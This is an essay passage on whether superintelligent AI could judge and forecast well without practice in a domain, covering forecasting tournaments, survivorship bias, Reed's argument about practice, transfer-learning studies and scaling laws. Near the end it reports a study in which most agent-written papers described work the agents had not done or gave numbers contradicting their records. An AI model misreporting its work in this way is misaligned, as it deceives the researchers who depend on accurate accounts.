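By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, all about short-range events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, although both underestimated AI progress. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a formula that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about extinction. This is a fairly weak test, because there were few questions and the groups' scores were close together. But it gives no reason to think that whoever forecasts the next two years best should also be trusted about 2100, and the same doubt would apply to an AI with an excellent short-range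 record.

What happens by 2100 will do little to settle the dispute, because there is only one Earth and nobody will be left to score the forecasts if the event occurs. Even if researchers could watch many independent copies of the Earth until then, they would need a lot of them. If the superforecasters' 1% were correct, it would take about 63 copies for their expected lead in Brier score over the specialists to reach twice its standard error. If the specialists' 6% were correct, it would take about 361 copies for their lead over the superforecasters to reach the same threshold.

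### A record that only survivors can read

The gap in the Brookhaven argument came from a related problem. Physicists had taken the Earth's long survival as evidence that natural collisions, and so colliders, were safe. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would observe this even if such collisions often destroyed planets.

Suppose the laws of nature either make such disasters impossible or cause them to destroy half of all planets every billion years. In the dangerous universe, only 1 planet in 16 would last four billion years. But in either universe, everyone alive to look at their planet's history would find a clean record. Philosophers disagree about whether people should still think the safe universe more likely because it would contain more survivors. Either way, people can't apply the rule of three to their clean record, because they could not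 have seen a failure.

Observers will always find that their own planet has survived, so Tegmark and Bostrom looked for other evidence of how often disasters destroy planets. If such disasters were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before many disasters had happened. Earth formed billions of years after the first planets like it, which suggests that such disasters are rare. Ord and colleagues point out that this correction depends on a complicated model of how planets form, so it could also be flawed.

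The Moon's craters also show how often large asteroids have passed through this part of the solar system, and they would be there whether or not life on Earth had survived. A superintelligence might find more evidence of this kind in data that astronomers and geologists already have. It would help much less with dangers that people have only recently created, because these have left no traces.

### Dangers missing from the list

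All these methods start with a named event, such as a meltdown or an asteroid impact. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue that nobody can yet list the events that need probabilities for the most advanced AI. A drug regulator who worries about liver damage knows what it looks like and can count cases, but some harms that AI might cause have never happened and nobody has thought of them.

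The three reactor meltdowns suggest how incomplete a list can be. A rule that I. J. Good developed from Alan Turing's wartime work estimates the chance that the next case will be of a new kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total number of cases

If all three meltdowns count as different kinds, the estimate is 3/3, or 100%. Three cases are too few to take that figure literally, but it is a reason not to assume that past accidents show most of what can go wrong. For AI catastrophes, there are no cases to put into the formula.

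Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible disasters while a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the likelihood and cost of each. The teams would repeat the process regularly so that fewer dangers remained unimagined. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta.

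Carpenter and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show that this process can produce better estimates than past events alone. The result depends on assumptions about the cost of writing and assessing scenarios, and it doesn't show that real teams would imagine the right disasters. Each added detail also makes a story less probable, but people often find detailed stories more believable. That is one reason to keep the writers and the underwriters separate, and an AI that did both jobs would lose this protection.

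A superintelligence could imagine far more disasters than a committee and work out their consequences in more depth. It could also set aside some probability for dangers it had missed. For a new rocket, the history of Soyuz, Atlas and Delta gives a rough idea of how much to set aside. Advanced AI has no comparable history, so a superintelligence would have to choose that figure with almost nothing to check it against.

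## Whether general intelligence can replace practice in a domain

A superintelligence that can't check its estimates in one field might still rely on general ability it developed in others. Much of the AI industry is counting on something like this. Companies are concentrating on AI that writes code and does AI research, in the hope that automated researchers will soon build systems that are better at everything else. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that this won't happen quickly, because nobody gets good at a task without practising it. He calls his claims "bombastic", but he sets out his reasoning step by step.

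### Reed's case for practice

Reed notes that a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. He infers from such uneven abilities that models get good at whatever they have practised and don't acquire a single general ability. Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI, describes an engineer spending a week on each exercise to fix one fault in a leading model. If ability carried over easily from one task to another, this work would hardly be worthwhile.

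Practice requires data, and Reed thinks the data don't exist for most tasks. Programming is an exception, because the internet is full of finished code and a model that learns to predict code learns to write it. For most other work, the internet has descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He also doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

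The usual answer is that AI will come to need far fewer examples. Reed replies that greater sample efficiency gets more out of existing data but doesn't help if there is no relevant data.

He doesn't think simulations can replace practice either. An AI confined to a data centre could judge its improvement only by test scores, which can mislead. On SWE-bench, a programming test, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

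Reed also objects to simulations on grounds he traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argues that people reveal what they want by how they behave in a market. Until they can buy a new product, information about how much they want it doesn't exist, so no simulation can copy it. Reed has a similar experience with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the plans are worthless about five minutes after the other players start to act.

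Reed still expects superintelligence eventually. He thinks most of its abilities will have to come from using AI throughout the economy and collecting the results, which is slow and expensive.

### Descriptions, experiments and learning on the job

Some AI results count against the strictest reading of this argument. General-purpose language models forecast almost as well as professional forecasters, and models with extra forecasting practice have not beaten the best general ones. AI can also diagnose many rare diseases from published descriptions, although few patients have ever had them. Companies don't disclose everything they train on, so the general models may have had more practice than outsiders know. Forecasting and diagnosis consist mostly of reading and writing an answer, whereas Reed's examples include negotiating with the Houthis and winning a knife fight. Reading descriptions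 is probably better preparation for judging than for acting, so his argument is weaker for a mind that only has to judge.

The point about zero data is correct, but a domain rarely has no relevant data at all. Nuclear engineers had hardly any meltdowns to learn from, so they estimated the risk of one using data on pump and valve failures. Whether a fact is relevant depends partly on how well someone understands its connection to the question, so a superintelligence should find relevant data that people have overlooked. The disagreement between Reed and his critics is about how much it would find.

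Some of the missing data will also appear as time passes. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) report in *Future-as-Label* that training a language model on real outcomes, which nobody had to label by hand, improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes how to produce practice questions in bulk from daily news. But Xu (2026) points out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that nobody has tested whether such practice carries over to expert tournaments or to investing real money. Such practice also works only where someone records the outcome, which excludes defendants whom no judge releases.

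A capable mind can also create data by choosing good experiments. Suppose any one of 1,000 possible causes could explain a fault, and a test can show whether the true cause is in any group the tester chooses. Checking the causes one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, but halving the list each time takes only ten. Greater intelligence can't reduce that number, because a yes-or-no answer can't be relied on to rule out more than half the possibilities. If each answer is right only 60% of the time, even the best choice of tests requires about 340. A superintelligence could therefore save a lot of work, but in a messy field it would still need hundreds of results, and experiments can't supply that many for events such as coups.

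Reed also considers whether automated researchers could design an AI that learns extremely fast on the job. He doubts they could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems. TabPFN's success after training on invented tables is evidence against this view, though its makers needed real tables to discover some of its weaknesses.

Simulation works best where people already know the rules. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself and within days surpassed what people had learned over centuries. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on an internet forum, warns against expecting the same elsewhere, since only a game with known rules provides unlimited practice of this kind. Hayek's objection is strongest when people react to something new. Their past choices give some idea of how they will react, but Reed is probably right that the rest has to come from watching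 them.

### How far a mind could exceed ours

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that human brains are far from the limits of what physics allows. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if it took 1,000 transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural signal, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. It would never need to sleep, and it could make copies of itself that share their experiences. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the quality of its thinking to improve.

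Thinking faster doesn't make outcomes arrive sooner. For a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person, waiting three months for a result would be like waiting 2,500 years. Copying is a better answer to Reed's view that practice is necessary. A thousand copies working in different hospitals could together gain a thousand years of experience in one year, so the practice might not take long once hospitals allowed it. Copying would help much less with presidential elections, because all the copies would be watching the same few.

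François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, doubts that anything could be that much more intelligent than people. In posts from March 2026, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, roughly how much a mind can do with the information it has. Such a ratio has an upper bound, so he compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, which matters less and less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. He accepts that clever people are not quite at the bound and that machines have more speed and memory, but he thinks people can get much of the benefit of that speed and memory from external tools.

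There must be a limit to how well any learner can judge from limited data, since even the ideal learner in Solomonoff's theory makes mistakes until it has seen enough. Nobody has measured how close people are to that limit, and the gap probably differs from task to task. Simple formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average, so the clinicians were at least that far from the best possible judgement on those tasks.

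The economics writer Noah Smith suggests that AI could discover a lot even if Chollet is right about individual minds. Some patterns may be too complicated for a person to grasp or explain, but still regular enough for a machine to use. Smith calls these patterns "cloud laws". His main example is language, which linguists never managed to reduce to simple principles but which language models now produce fluently. He thinks economics and politics might have cloud laws too.

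AI weather models already seem to use such patterns. But they learned from decades of global records, and language models learned from an enormous amount of text. A complicated pattern usually takes more cases to learn than a simple one. Smith's idea is therefore a good reason for optimism about messy subjects with plentiful data, but a much weaker one for subjects with few cases, such as coups.

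### Transfer between skills in people

Experiments on people give Reed some support. In 1901, the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles and found that the skill carried over only partly to other sizes and shapes. More recently, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed research on whether chess lessons, music lessons or memory exercises make people better at unrelated tasks. The benefits were small, and they almost disappeared in studies that gave the comparison group some other engaging activity.

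But these studies test whether practice at one thing helps with another, and a superintelligence would also have far more general ability. General ability helps people across fields. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they usually learn new jobs faster.

In the Good Judgment Project, Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that volunteers who scored higher on reasoning tests tended to make better forecasts. But the correlation was modest, and how often people updated their forecasts predicted accuracy better. Most of the volunteers were well educated, and studying only fairly able people tends to understate how much ability matters. The study also can't show what a mind far outside the human range would achieve.

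### Training AI on problems with checkable answers

Researchers can run cleaner experiments on AI, because they can train copies of one model on a single subject and test them on others. They usually use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and so makes similar answers more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the answers.

Ability carries over between problems of this type. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that practice on algorithm puzzles improved performance by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, programming and science all benefited from training in other subjects, whereas logic, simulation and work with tables improved mainly through direct practice. The models' original training text contains less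 of these three. Training in other subjects may therefore have drawn out knowledge the models already had, which would not help in a field where they had little.

Training models in mathematics or programming helps them less in less orderly subjects. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), models with extra training in one or both improved by 11.08% on mathematics and 5.82% on programming, but got 0.27% worse at tasks that depend on broad knowledge. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a model's other abilities fairly well but added little to them.

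The training method strongly affects whether gains in one domain transfer to others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains. They then trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems in different ways. Before this training, the model averaged 45.7 on tasks such as conversation and following instructions. Two copies trained to imitate worked solutions fell to 21.1 and 29.0, while a copy trained by reinforcement learning rose to 53.2. More than half of that rise came from one test of conversational questions, and the copy's score for following instructions hardly changed.

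Training in one domain can help or hurt performance in others, depending on the model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two models, based on Qwen3 and Gemma 3, that had identical mathematics training. On many other tasks, one improved while the other got worse.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the problems from that of the reward. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, either mathematics problems or open-ended requests. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a "reward model", a network that had learned which answers people tend to prefer. The last column shows how often another language model preferred a copy's answers to those of an early version of GPT-4.

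| Training | Mathematics problems solved | Conversations won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, with an answer checker | 79.8% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, with the reward model | 78.8% | 65.8% |
| Open-ended requests, with the reward model | 79.2% | 79.4% |

Practice on checkable mathematics improved conversation considerably, but open-ended practice improved it more and raised the mathematics score almost as much as the mathematics practice did. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, still did worse at conversation than the model with open-ended practice, winning 65.0% of its conversations.

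This is evidence that some general ability transfers, at least in small models. It is much weaker evidence about judgement, because the conversation test measures which answer another model picks as better. The reward model also had to learn from a large record of people's preferences, and people can prefer an answer that turns out to be wrong.

Practice on right-or-wrong problems can make a model more accurate but its stated probabilities less trustworthy. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that this happens because a simple reward for correct answers treats a confident mistake and a cautious one alike. Researchers can correct this by adding a Brier score to the reward, but only where they have outcomes to score.

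### Work that nobody can check automatically

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They regard AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of societal change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on those abilities.

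Part of their evidence comes from an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 per agent to run its language model. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded what the agents wrote. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those in the original papers. But they soon rejected those ideas on the basis of small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

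The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded to the criticism by adding caveats, and they finished with more than half of the money unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study, acknowledges that the study's leaders are known for their position on AI progress and recruited some collaborators with different views. A second agent, using another company's model, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

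*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports similar results from other sciences. Researchers at American national laboratories suggested follow-ups to their own work and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met every condition. That is a strict standard, but 114 of the papers also failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agents' records.

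But difficulty in checking the work can't be the whole explanation. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents could measure their progress, but the best achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement. They seem to have struggled more to come up with a good idea than to recognise one.

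Reed's argument may explain this. Published papers describe finished research and leave out most of the dead ends, so models are trained on a lot of writing about research but little about how researchers choose what to try next. Yet AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, where papers leave out dead ends just as thoroughly. A mathematical AI can at least test each step of an argument as it goes, which may partly make up for the missing record of failed attempts.

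### How far computation can replace data

Language models make it possible to measure how well extra computation makes up for scarce data. A model's loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability it gave to the word or part of a word ("token") that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 5% chance would have a loss of about 3. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the loss closely follows

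loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *N* is the number of adjustable weights in the model, *D* is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. *E* is the irreducible uncertainty of text. The second term is roughly the approximation error of a model of limited size, and the third is roughly the estimation error from limited data. If the model were infinitely large, the second term would vanish, but *E* + *B* / *D*^β would remain.

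*Limits to Learning* treats model size as thinking and data as observation, and argues that observation soon becomes the limit. It offers readers a choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. Treating size and data this way is a reasonable reading of the formula, but *B* depends on the training method, and a model trained with a better method can learn more from the same text.

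Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how much more. They allowed themselves only 200 million tokens, but as much computation as they liked. With standard methods, making the model larger or repeating the text more often eventually made it worse, because it began to memorise the text. The team fixed this with a penalty on large weights about 30 times stronger than usual. The loss then fell steadily with size:

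loss = 0.05 / *N*^1.02 + 3.43, with *N* in billions

A model with 1.4 billion weights is already within about 0.04 of the limit, so a far larger one would gain almost nothing. Training several models separately and combining their predictions worked better, probably because each picks up different patterns in the text.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Typical probability of the right token |
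|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 | 2.4% |
| One unlimited model with a strong penalty | 3.43 | 3.2% |
| Unlimited models of unlimited size, combined | 3.17 | 4.2% |

The last two losses are extrapolations. Kim and colleagues estimate that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last row. A combination of five real models did as well as standard training on 3.75 times as much text, so most of this benefit doesn't require infinite computation. The stock of text on the web grows by about 3% a year, so it would take more than fifty years to grow fivefold.

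The team's results for larger amounts of text suggest that all three methods approach about the same minimum loss, roughly 1.9. But at 200 million tokens, unlimited computation therefore removes just under a third of the avoidable loss, meaning the loss above that minimum, and leaves the rest. Halving the avoidable loss with any of the methods would take around 18 to 20 times as much text. Kim and colleagues used fairly simple methods, so a cleverer one might do better.

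In a separate test, the team gave extra mathematics training to a model already trained on a large amount of general text. A combination of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens slightly outscored a single model trained on 73 billion in the usual way. Extra computation can therefore greatly reduce the data a model needs in a subject it already partly knows.

All these experiments tested models on the same kind of material they had trained on. If the fivefold gain also held in a field with ten recorded cases, those cases would be worth about fifty, but nobody has shown that it would. With no relevant cases, there is no data for computation to make more useful. A superintelligence choosing a drone for Ukraine could use physics to rule out designs that are too heavy to fly. But to choose between two that fly equally well, it would probably need to know how soldiers use them and how the enemy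 responds, which somebody would have to find out by trying them at the front.
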